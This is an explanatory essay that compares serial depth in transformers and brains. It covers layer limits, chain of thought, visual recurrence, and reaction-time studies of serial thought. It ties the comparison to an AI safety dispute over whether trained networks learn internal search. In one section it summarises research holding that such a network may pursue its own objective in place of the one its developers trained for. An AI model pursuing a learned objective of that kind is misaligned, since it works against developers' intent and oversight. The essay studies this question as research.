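# Serial depth, recurrence and chain of thought in brains and transformers

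## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Almost all current large language models run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. It produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece it works through a fixed number of processing stages, or layers, in a fixed order. The brain's circuits, by contrast, contain loops, so activity can return to the same group of neurons for further processing, for a fraction of a second or for as long as a problem takes. A transformer can also spend longer on a hard problem, but only by writing out intermediate text and reading it back.

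The difference matters to a dispute in AI safety research. Some researchers expect training to give neural networks a general ability to search for ways to reach a goal, partly because evolution gave people that ability. How well the human example applies to transformers depends in part on whether they can run the same kinds of computation as brains. The number of steps each can take in sequence matters more to that question than the total amount of computation.

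### Steps in sequence and steps in total

Someone who adds 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 6 from left to right performs seven additions, each of which has to wait for the one before. Four people working together can also reach the total with seven additions, but in only three rounds. In the first round they add neighbouring pairs and get 4, 5, 14 and 8; in the second, two of them get 9 and 22; in the third, one of them gets 31. With enough people, adding a million numbers would take 999,999 additions but only 20 rounds.

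Serial depth is the length of a computation's longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For adding eight numbers, it is seven if they are added one at a time and three if pairs are added in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the same rule to neural networks. Combining n inputs takes a depth of log₂ n if the operation, like addition, gives the same result however the inputs are grouped. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and is not enormous. Without the size limit, the measure would be of little use, because an exponentially large lookup table with an entry for every possible input can replace a long chain of steps.

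Many problems do not seem to allow regrouping. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a formula gives its position at any later time. With five, each collision depends on where the earlier collisions sent the balls. The only known way to find the state after a hundred collisions is to work through them in order, so extra processors do not help. Nearly everyone in the field believes that some problems of this kind have no shortcut, but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved it.

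### How information moves through a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, updates the vector at each token's position with a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The network recomputes the weights each time, based on how relevant each position appears to be. The second part is a small network that processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one token from these probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and starts the next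 forward pass.

To avoid recomputing all the earlier positions for every new token, the software stores the results that attention will need again, layer by layer, in the key-value cache. This cache gives a new token access to a great deal of past computation, but a result computed at one layer is available only to higher layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the computation at token t and layer ℓ can read the state of an earlier token t′ at layer ℓ′ only if ℓ′ is smaller than ℓ.

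Suppose that a model has 40 layers and that layer 30 completes some intermediate result. At the next token, layers 31 to 40 can use that result and layers 1 to 30 cannot. If ten more layers suffice to finish the job, the restriction costs nothing. If they do not, moving on to further tokens will not help, because the partial result can only keep climbing until it reaches the top. However long the text, a chain of unwritten steps is at most 40 layers long. (A layer contains several elementary operations in sequence, so the depth in such operations is larger, but it too has a ceiling for a text of given length.)

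The sampled token is the one exception. It enters the next forward pass at the bottom, where all 40 layers can work on it, so over T tokens a chain of steps can run through as many as 40 × T layers. But Wang and colleagues point out that a token drawn from a vocabulary of size |V| carries at most log₂ |V| bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The top-layer vector used to sample the token holds far more information, but a standard transformer discards that vector.

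*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the consequence with an ambiguous word. A user tells a model that Fred has taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model replies as if Fred were at a river, but when asked next whether he will find a cash machine there, it says he very probably will. Mozer and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier study of Google's Gemma 2, in which the word "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers and took on the river meaning only deep in the network. If the model settles the meaning at layer six, layers one to five cannot use it when processing any later token. The example comes from a 2025 model, and Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this mistake much less often, although information takes the same route through them.

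Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. No layer depends on the output of a higher layer at an earlier token, so a computer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, layer by layer. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction brings no benefit when a trained model generates text, because it has to do that one token at a time anyway.

### Recurrence and chain of thought

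Recurrence means feeding a network's internal state back into the same circuits, so that the wiring does not fix the number of steps. Mozer and colleagues write it as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the state at time t is a function of the previous state and any new input. They describe the brain as a system of this kind, whose state keeps evolving as sensory input alters it. Engineers have long built recurrent neural networks on the same equation, but these lost appeal in the 1990s because they were hard to train. A standard transformer has no such loop within a forward pass, though some newer language models have one.

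The equation also describes a type of task called state tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a sequence of changes to it. Mozer and colleagues report a guessing game in which a version of Gemini 3 was supposed to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. To stay consistent, the model only had to keep track of the range its answers had left open. The error illustrates a failure of state tracking, but it isn't evidence that limited depth was the cause, because three guesses are far too few to use up a large model's layers.

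Instead of recurrence, a standard transformer has chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes and then reads before answering. Like recurrence, this is a loop that lets the number of steps grow with the problem, but it feeds back only the tokens, not the internal state.

### Search, and the argument from human minds

Search means generating candidate actions or solutions, evaluating them against a goal and choosing among them. A chess program searches when it builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and picks the most promising move. An amortised policy is a learned mapping from situation to action that gives the results of search without searching at the time of use. For example, a network trained on millions of games can go straight from a position to a good move. Beren Millidge explains in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*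 that the policy is called amortised because training takes a lot of computation and each later use takes little. The best game-playing programs combine the two, using a learned policy to propose moves and search to examine them. In Millidge's reading of the cognitive science, people also combine them, acting from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is divided, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

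Behaviour alone does not reveal which of the two is at work. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which set the terms of this debate, counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The definition is harder to apply to a trained network than to a chess program. *Searching for Search*, a later essay, acknowledges that clear examples of search are easy to name but that nobody can yet say what the general class contains.

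The argument from human minds starts from how widely people can apply one ability. The same person can plan a shopping trip, reorganise an office and find a route across a continent, and can do many such tasks without having done them before. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) describes this ability as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. In his account, people narrow the options first instead of inventing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning to buy groceries looks for a free hour, then for a shop near where they will be at that time. One or two constraints like these rule out most of the possibilities before the person considers any details. The process can also use itself to solve part of a problem, as when someone who can find a route between any two cities plans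 the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by first planning the drive to San Francisco.

Why would training produce such a thing in a network? One reason is compression. Directions through a single long maze may take up more room than a method for solving mazes in general, and training tends to favour compact solutions. The other reason is variety, for which Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has a budget P of optimisation, measured in bits, to spread over N kinds of situation that each call for a different policy. It can spend f(x) of the budget on building a searcher that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

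(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If, for illustration, each bit of search costs ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, the sum becomes P/N + x(1 − 10/N), and search pays as soon as there are more than ten kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the simplifications are questionable. They also note that x has a maximum, since the trained network has only so much computation available when it runs.

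Whether a network searches matters for safety, because a network that searches has an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its developers trained for. In an example from the same paper, every door in the training mazes is red, and a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to pursue red things instead. Humans are again the precedent, since evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who can decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues put limited weight on this comparison, which they call "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Wentworth relies more heavily on the human case, which is his main evidence that general-purpose search exists and that a selection process can find it.

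### The objection from recurrence

An existence proof carries over only to systems that resemble the original in the respects that matter. Millidge, while professing a good deal of uncertainty, suggests that today's networks may not: search takes repeated steps and branching, and a forward pass of fixed length without recurrence makes powerful search inside the network hard to implement. Hubinger and colleagues had made room for the point in 2019, when they listed the ability to save and recall intermediate results among the things that favour learned search and gave a recurrent network as a simple case. In terms of their toy model, fixed depth lowers the maximum of x. Set out in full, the objection has three premises:

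1. Human general-purpose search relies on recurrence.
2. A transformer has no recurrence within the forward pass that produces a token.
3. General-purpose search needs recurrence.

If search needs recurrence and the forward pass has none, then a single pass cannot contain general-purpose search, regardless of how brains work. The premise about people instead explains why the human example is misleading, since evolution acted on circuits that already had loops.

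The conclusion applies only to a single forward pass. Millidge distinguishes search within one pass from search across many, where the text carries partial results forward. The conclusion also depends heavily on what "needs" means, because a stack of 40 layers has room for a short search, and a network can evaluate many candidates in parallel without extra depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use complexity theory to make a more careful version of the argument. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain general planning problems, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. Experiments are needed to determine how much planning is too much for a network of realistic size.

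Each premise can be false even if the others are true, so it makes sense to test them separately. The claim about people can be tested against neuroscience and psychology, the claim about transformers against mathematical proofs about fixed-depth networks, and the claim about search against what researchers find inside trained networks.

We can compare brains and transformers on a small puzzle. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row in places 1 to 5. A list of n swaps gives pairs of places whose cups are exchanged: 2 with 5, then 1 with 2, and so on. The task is to say which cup ends up in each place. This tests state tracking and almost nothing else. Five cups can stand in only 120 different orders, so there is little to remember, but n can be as large as the tester likes. State tracking is also part of search, because anyone considering a sequence of actions has to work out how each would leave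 things for the next. A person would normally follow the swaps one at a time, which takes n steps in sequence. There was a quicker way for the eight numbers, but it is less obvious whether there is one here, because swapping 2 with 5 and then 1 with 2 leaves the cups in a different order from the same two swaps in reverse.

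## How much does the brain rely on repeated processing?

The objection from recurrence starts from the claim that human search relies on passing activity through the same circuits repeatedly. The brain does contain loops, but it is harder to say how much of its work depends on them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from vision, where researchers can time the brain's responses to within a few milliseconds.

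### A hundred steps in half a second

A neuron needs a few milliseconds to take in signals and respond, which makes it about a million times slower than an electronic switch. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, argued that the most obvious limit on theories of the mind is the very small number of steps in sequence that intelligent activity has time for. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, gave the arithmetic. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, the brain has time for

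500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps.

The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and handled them less generally. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must do these tasks by running a huge number of neurons in parallel, about 10¹¹ by their estimate, with each sending the next only a few bits at a time.

This "hundred-step rule" limits serial depth, and the limit rises with the time available. At 5 milliseconds a step, a minute allows 12,000 steps and an hour allows 720,000. At 10 milliseconds a step, these figures are halved. All of them are upper limits, because part of any half-second response is spent moving the mouth or hand.

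The rule limits how much serial search a brain can do quickly. A strong chess player who sees a good move at a glance has no time to examine thousands of positions one after another, as a program can. The player must be weighing many possibilities in parallel or, more simply, using an amortised policy. Given a minute, the same player has time for a real search.

But we can't tell from a limit on the number of steps whether the brain repeats any of them. A hundred steps could be one pass through a hundred groups of neurons, or ten passes through the same ten groups.

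### The first sweep through the visual system

The route through the visual system is short. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2007) counts up to ten stages between the retina and the high-level areas of the temporal lobe, where some neurons respond to particular kinds of object. *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons* (Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues, 2001) collects response times from monkeys and other primates. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the image first reaches the cortex, respond after about 40 milliseconds, and those in the temporal areas after about 80 to 110. There are roughly six stages along the way, so each adds about 10 milliseconds.

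This first wave of activity, called the feedforward sweep, travels from lower areas to higher ones. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) propose in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* that the sweep quickly picks out the combinations of features that the visual system is wired to detect. Signals that travel sideways within an area, or back down from higher areas, then change what the neurons respond to.

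The sweep can do a lot by itself. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people photographs they had never seen before, for just 20 milliseconds each. Participants had to respond if a photograph contained an animal and hold back if it didn't. Reaction times would have included the time needed to move, so the experimenters recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, a distinct signal developed at the front of the head on the trials where people held back.

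That signal might have reflected a simple visual difference between the two sets of photographs. To rule this out, VanRullen and Thorpe later asked 16 people to look for animals in one block of pictures and vehicles in the next, so that the same pictures were targets in some blocks and not in others. VanRullen reports that brain activity still diverged at about 150 milliseconds, depending only on what people were looking for. Practice does not seem to shorten the process. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new ones just as fast as the familiar ones.

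Fast responses alone do not prove that one sweep through the visual system is enough, so VanRullen and Koch (2003), in *Visual selective behavior can be triggered by a feed-forward process*, tested this by showing a second image just after the first. If the earliest responses depend on a single sweep, the second image's signal should stay behind the first's and leave those responses unchanged. In one version, people had to respond to the letter P but not to B or R. On some trials, a P appeared for 26 milliseconds before a B or R replaced it, and people were aware of seeing only the second letter. Yet for about 25 milliseconds after people began to respond selectively, their responses were the same as if the P had appeared alone. Responses took roughly another 100 milliseconds to fully match what people had consciously seen. VanRullen and Koch concluded that such fast responses do not require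 feedback, although feedback kept the hidden letter active in the visual system for some time afterwards.

Even so, a fast response can include some repeated processing. Panzeri and colleagues simulated four layers, each with 800 excitatory neurons. When signals could travel only forward, information took about 5 milliseconds to pass through each layer. When neurons within a layer could also excite one another through learned connections, it took about 15 milliseconds, and these local loops helped when the incoming signal was noisy. The loops were this fast because background activity kept some neurons so close to firing that a small input could trigger them. Real visual areas take 10 to 20 milliseconds each, which leaves time for some local repetition even during the first sweep. Feedback between areas can also be fast. A 2014 review, *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition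 under challenging conditions*, gives delays as short as 10 milliseconds from one area to the one just below it. The 150-millisecond result therefore rules out long chains of repeated processing, but not short loops.

### What the loops contribute

According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025), every forward connection in the ventral stream, the series of visual areas that recognises objects, has one or more sideways or backward connections running in parallel. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) notes that responses in the inferior temporal cortex, at the top of the stream, keep changing after the first sweep of activity, even while the image stays still. Neither fact shows that recognition depends on the sideways and backward connections, because the later activity could be a by-product.

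Experiments that interfere with the loops provide better evidence. *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* (2022) describes an experiment in which Kar and DiCarlo divided images into two groups, according to whether the object could be identified early or only late from activity in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex. They then inactivated parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that they expected to support recurrent processing. The monkeys became much worse at recognising objects in the late group and hardly any worse at recognising those in the early group. This is good evidence that recognising some images depends on more than the first sweep, though it does not show how many times the signals go round.

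The same task may require recurrent processing for some pictures but not others. In a variant of the animal task that the 2014 review discusses, a mask (a second image that follows the first and disrupts its processing) impaired performance more when the animals were farther away. The review argues that feedback matters most when objects are partly hidden or the image is poor. Masks can also help show where in the human brain recurrent processing occurs. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie and colleagues (2025) scanned 27 people while a mask followed each object either early, when it would cut recurrent processing short, or late. They compared how accurately the object could be identified from brain activity in the two conditions, in early visual areas and in a higher area that represents objects. They concluded that recurrence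 changes how the brain's representations of different objects relate to one another.

The 2020 study *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery* compared brain activity while people looked at images with activity while they imagined them. It found signs of processing that moved up and down the visual hierarchy about 11 times a second. At that rate a full cycle takes about 90 milliseconds, so five or six fit into half a second. The rhythm is indirect evidence, but it suggests that recognising an object takes a handful of passes through the hierarchy rather than hundreds.

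The work done on each pass matters as much as the number of passes. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, separate shallow uses of feedback from deeper ones. When a person looks for red berries, the brain might simply boost its response to red before the image arrives. This takes one sweep down and one sweep up, and a feedforward network with an added control signal could do much the same. In iterative inference, the brain makes a first guess, then repeatedly uses it to reinterpret the details and uses those details to improve the guess. For example, to trace a contour through a cluttered picture, a rule that joins neighbouring edges if they line up can be applied to the clearest pieces first, and the linked pieces then help resolve the doubtful ones. An artificial network with lateral connections of this kind matched leading feedforward networks at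 tracing contours with far fewer parameters. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte think that the brain combines both uses, though they say that its reasons for using recurrence are less clear than the fact that it does.

Repetition also lets a network spend more time on hard images. Spoerer and colleagues built a recurrent network that stops when its uncertainty about an image falls below a chosen threshold. It finished quickly on many images and ran longer on difficult ones. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that it was about as accurate as each of three feedforward networks of different sizes when its threshold was set so that it used the same amount of computation on average. Recurrence therefore let one network replace all three by trading speed for accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy for a given amount of computation.

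### Unrolling a loop

If a recurrent network runs for a limited time, a feedforward network can always reproduce what it computes. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain this with a network of three areas in a row, some of whose connections lead back to lower areas or round to the same one. Suppose that it runs for three time steps. An engineer could lay three copies of it end to end and replace every backward connection with one that leads forward to the next copy. The resulting network has nine areas and no loops, and it gives the same answer. This operation is called unrolling. With the equation for recurrence from the previous section, three steps amount to

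s₃ = f(f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂), x₃),

and the unrolled network has a separate copy of the circuit for each f.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that a brain is more than a deep feedforward network folded up to save space, and that its loops affect what it can compute. They point out that feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, since setting all the backward connections of a recurrent network to zero produces a feedforward network. More importantly, the unrolled version of a brain may be impossible to build, because unrolling a recurrent network takes a copy of every neuron for every step, as Mozer and colleagues note. If all 10¹¹ neurons in a brain took a step every 5 milliseconds, a network that reproduced half a second of its activity would need 100 copies, or 10¹³ neurons, and one that reproduced a minute would need 12,000 copies, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Unrolling a calculation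 that involves only a small part of the brain takes fewer neurons, but still 100 or 12,000 times as many as the original circuit for the same durations.

Replacing a loop with separate layers also multiplies the connections. In a brain, each connection takes up space and uses energy, and its strength is set either by limited experience or by a genome of limited size. A recurrent network can learn an operation once and reuse it, whereas a feedforward network with separate weights in each layer, such as a standard transformer, has to learn the operation again at each layer that uses it. This need not be a great handicap in practice. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a very deep kind of feedforward vision network. Forcing certain layers to share weights makes these networks equivalent to recurrent ones, and it made little difference to their scores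 on standard tests. Not every deep network has a compact recurrent equivalent, because a loop saves connections only when the same operation is useful repeatedly.

For brief tasks of fixed length, unrolling recurrence into feedforward stages removes much of the difference between a brain and a transformer. A feedforward network with a modest number of stages could in principle do whatever the visual system does in 150 milliseconds. Recurrence in vision is therefore weak evidence that a transformer's forward pass lacks something essential.

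Recurrent and unrolled networks still differ on tasks that can be any length. Suppose that someone follows the swaps in the cup puzzle one at a time, and that each swap takes one trip round a loop. The same loop works for ten swaps or ten thousand, provided that the person has enough time and makes no mistakes. An unrolled network needs a separate copy of the circuit for each swap, so one with 100 copies cannot follow a 101st swap in the same way. A feedforward network might have a quicker method, but unrolling does not supply one. Because a brain runs for a limited time, one feedforward network could in theory reproduce everything it does in a lifetime. But an 80-year life contains about 5 × 10¹¹ steps of 5 milliseconds, and the network would need a copy of the brain for each step, which is a good reason not to treat recurrent and feedforward networks as interchangeable.

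More input also makes a transformer wider instead of deeper, so it doesn't count as an unrolled brain. An unrolled recurrent network gets deeper with each input because it gains another copy of the circuit. A transformer processes each new token as one more position, with the same number of layers. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a transformer that has to keep updating a state will therefore eventually run out of layers.

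### Counting the brain's depth in layers

A short stretch of brain activity corresponds to some feedforward network, but estimates of that network's depth depend mostly on what is counted. One informal estimate from online discussions of AI puts a single area of the cortex at about 14 layers of a simple artificial network, and a sweep through several areas at up to 140. In the same estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers of two parts each, has a depth of 192. The figures for the cortex come from adding up the layers of cells that a signal crosses, with a single large neuron treated as about eight artificial layers because imitating one takes a network several layers deep. Including local feedback raises the figure for a single area to between 60 and 140. Across ten areas, that would make the brain three to seven times as deep as GPT-3 instead of slightly shallower.

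More precise measurements would not solve this problem, because the units are different. In a synaptic step, a neuron combines signals from up to thousands of others over several milliseconds and passes on very little information. It is also unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Early models of recurrent memory updated all their neurons together, in rounds of perhaps 10 to 30 milliseconds, and needed several rounds to retrieve anything. Panzeri and colleagues got useful retrieval in about 15 milliseconds because their simulated neurons could influence one another at any moment rather than in rounds.

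No single rate converts neural steps into transformer layers, because the two do different kinds of work. A transformer layer can draw on thousands of earlier tokens at once, so a person might need many neural steps to recall an exact word from several pages back, where a transformer needs a few layers. For other operations, the transformer could need more layers than the brain needs steps, since it can take many artificial layers to imitate one neuron.

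A neuron's depth in logic gates, the units of circuit theory, also depends on how a gate is defined. If each gate has two inputs, adding up signals from 4,096 neurons takes at least 12 rounds, because log₂ 4,096 = 12. If a gate can take a majority vote among any number of inputs, a simplified neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are active is only one gate deep. Gate-depth figures for language models, such as those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depend on similar definitions, so comparing them directly with the hundred steps of a half-second response would be a mistake.

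Because it is uncertain what counts as a step, it is safer to compare how the depths grow than to compare their totals. The brain completes about twice as many steps in twice the time, while a transformer's forward pass has the same number of layers for every token, easy or hard. In a half-second response, the brain takes roughly a hundred steps, which is too close to a large model's hundred or so layers to show that either is deeper, given the uncertain units. A clear advantage for the brain could appear only in tasks long enough for its steps to run into the thousands, as they may in deliberate multi-step thought.

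## How do people carry out long chains of reasoning?

People can think about one problem for hours, but when they think deliberately they follow far fewer lines of thought at once than one might expect from a brain with 10¹¹ neurons. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary the mental work needed to answer simple questions by a known amount and measure how long people take to answer.

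### Response times that rise in a straight line

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed people between one and six digits, one after another, and a test digit about two seconds later. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. With s digits to remember, they took on average about

397 + 38 × s milliseconds,

which comes to 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits in succession, at 25 to 30 a second. This is about four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. In a second experiment, people used the same list for 120 trials on average, and each extra digit still cost 38 milliseconds.

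People also seem to go through the whole list after finding the digit. If they stopped at a match, they would need (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in the list and s when it was not, so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. The two lines were about equally steep for lists of two or more digits. Sternberg suggested that checking for a match after each comparison might take longer than going through the rest of the list.

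A straight line is weaker evidence for serial processing than it appears. Sternberg had ruled out one kind of parallel process, in which all the comparisons start together and run independently, each as fast as it would alone. The response then has to wait for the slowest comparison, which tends to take longer when there are six than when there are two, so response times would still rise, but less steeply than they did. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, objects that this leaves out parallel processes with limited capacity. If the comparisons shared a fixed supply of processing power, six of them would each run at a sixth of the normal speed and finish together after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, as long as a serial process would take. Townsend concludes that a rising line shows only that capacity is limited, whereas a flat line can be strong evidence of parallel processing.

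Townsend recommends better tests, such as slowing two parts of a task separately. If the parts run one after the other, delaying each by 50 milliseconds should add 100 milliseconds to the total time. If they run at the same time and the response needs both, the delays overlap and add less than 100 milliseconds.

Whichever account of memory scanning is right, the task itself has very little serial depth, because no comparison needs the result of another. A machine with six comparators could make all the comparisons at once and combine the results in three rounds. The slope of 38 milliseconds reflects people's limited capacity, which may also be why people do other tasks one step at a time.

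Turning an object in the mind looks more like a real chain, since each position leads to the next. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of angular shapes, each built from ten cubes. Each pair showed either the same shape from different angles or two mirror-image shapes. When the shapes were the same, people took about one second to say so if the orientations matched, and the time rose linearly with the angle between them, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees. The average speed of rotation was about 60 degrees a second, and turning the shape in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page. All eight people said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

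People's reports of rotating an image may not describe what produced the delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a rival explanation by Just and Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during a version of the task. They argued that a larger angle requires more glances back and forth to compare features, and that these glances explain why response time rises linearly with the angle, without any rotation of an image. Both explanations involve a sequence of steps, but the steps differ.

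### Following a line through the visual cortex

Researchers know more about the steps in curve tracing because they can observe the process in the brain. In *Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991), people saw two winding curves and two dots and had to say whether both dots lay on the same curve. They took longer when the dots were farther apart along the curve, although the straight-line distance between the dots was constant within each pattern size. This happened even when the image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, which left little time for useful eye movements. Doubling the size of the whole pattern made almost no difference to response times.

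Monkeys can learn a similar task, in which they keep their eyes on a fixed point, mentally trace the curve attached to it and then look at its far end. In early recordings, neurons in the primary visual cortex first responded to the image after 35 milliseconds. About 200 milliseconds later, neurons responding to the target curve began to fire more strongly than those responding to the other curve. In *A Growth-Cone Model for the Spread of Object-Based Attention during Contour Grouping*, Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema (2014) found that this extra activity reached neurons later if they responded to parts farther along the curve. It took about 50 milliseconds to cross each receptive field, the patch of the image to which a neuron responds. In the early recordings, it had seemed to appear along the whole curve at once.

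One detail of that experiment makes a chain of dependent steps especially likely. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) write in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* that the two curves came close together at one point, and that narrowing the gap there delayed the extra activity only on the part of the target curve beyond the gap. A general shortage of capacity would have slowed the response everywhere. Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema propose an explanation that also accounts for Jolicoeur and Ingleton's finding about size. Neurons in higher areas with large receptive fields can carry the signal in large steps where the curves are far apart, but only neurons with small receptive fields can follow one curve without picking up the other where they are close together.

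People's response times fit the same model. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, asked people whether two points lay on the same object in images of wedges and scrambled cartoon outlines. Each additional patch between the points added 22 to 24 milliseconds. The model did no better than its rivals on colour pictures and detailed cartoons, possibly because it used only the outlines. It is also somewhat uncertain whether attention spreads along the line or moves along it. In *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?* (2008), people were worse at noticing changes on an already traced part of the line when the changes came late in the tracing, which is evidence against attention covering the whole line by the end.

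Curve tracing is a serial process carried out by neurons that work in parallel. All the neurons along the curve respond to the image from the start, but the signal that marks them as part of the same curve has to pass from one to the next. Mollard and colleagues built a recurrent network that works this way and trained it only on short curves. It could then trace longer ones, because the same connections can pass the signal on as many times as necessary.

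### One decision at a time

When two signals come in quick succession, people respond late to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler's 1994 review, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes much of it to response selection, a central stage that can handle only one task at a time.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, turned this idea into a model with three stages: perception, decision and response. Perception and response can overlap with any stage of another task, but two decisions cannot overlap. Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, the decision 200 and the response 100, and the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived the second signal by 150 milliseconds, but the first decision lasts until 300. The second decision and response therefore each start 150 milliseconds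 late. If the signals are 200 milliseconds apart, there is no delay.

The model also predicts which difficulties will slow the second response. In the example, making the second signal harder to perceive does not delay the response as long as the extra time fits within the 150 milliseconds of waiting, whereas making the second decision harder delays it by the full extra time. Sigman and Dehaene tested such predictions by asking people to compare numbers while also judging tones. They varied the notation of the numbers to affect perception, how close the numbers were to the reference value to affect the decision, and how complex the response was to affect the response stage.

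Many neurons can still work in parallel on a single decision within the bottleneck. In Sigman and Dehaene's model, the decision stage adds up noisy evidence until it has enough to settle on an answer. It is unclear how much of the limit is built into the brain. Practice can greatly reduce the delay in some pairs of tasks, so some psychologists regard the bottleneck as partly a strategy. But practice helps less obviously with reasoning, because the next step is usually new and cannot begin until the last one has finished.

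### Passing a result to the next operation

In a chain of two operations, the second needs the result of the first, as when someone adds 2 to a digit and then compares the sum with 5. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, studied this simplest case and found that people do it slowly and imperfectly. At first, the second operation works on the original digit instead of the result. If the digit is 4, for example, a comparison that starts too early will begin by treating the number as smaller than 5, even though the correct sum, 6, is larger. People therefore carry out the two operations partly in parallel, and the overlap interferes with the task.

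Sackur and Dehaene also found that people can perform each operation on a digit they do not consciously see, but that chaining the two requires conscious perception. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared chained operations with independent ones performed in the same quick succession. Chaining added time beyond the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row and made response times more variable. Moving a result from one operation to the next apparently requires processing of its own.

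Global workspace theory offers an explanation. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Dehaene and others later developed it into an account of how the brain works. According to the theory, many specialised processors in the brain run in parallel and outside awareness. A widespread network of neurons, the workspace, takes up one item at a time and makes it available to all the processors. A processor for addition and a processor for comparison could each run without the workspace, but a sum would have to pass through it to get from one to the other. On this theory, consciousness is this general availability. That claim is much disputed, but the brain could still have a shared route with room for one item even if the claim is wrong.

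*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes how such a route could run a mental program. In each cycle of the proposed device, huge numbers of neurons process the current contents of the senses and memory in parallel. Their output provides evidence for various productions, which are rules for what to do under particular conditions. Groups of neurons accumulate this evidence until one production wins. The winning production changes the contents of the senses or memory, and the next cycle starts from there. The device acts as a router, sending on the results of parallel processors one at a time.

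In the cup puzzle, one production might be "if the next swap is 2 with 5, exchange the cups in those places and move on to the next swap". Each swap would take one cycle, so at half a second per cycle, 100 swaps would take 50 seconds.

*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and Roelfsema, 2013) describes a network built on similar principles. It can assign a value to a variable, retrieve it and check whether two variables have the same value. The network did simplified arithmetic and solved puzzles that involve moving blocks. Such models show that circuits resembling those of the cortex could run a serial program, but not that people's brains use these particular circuits.

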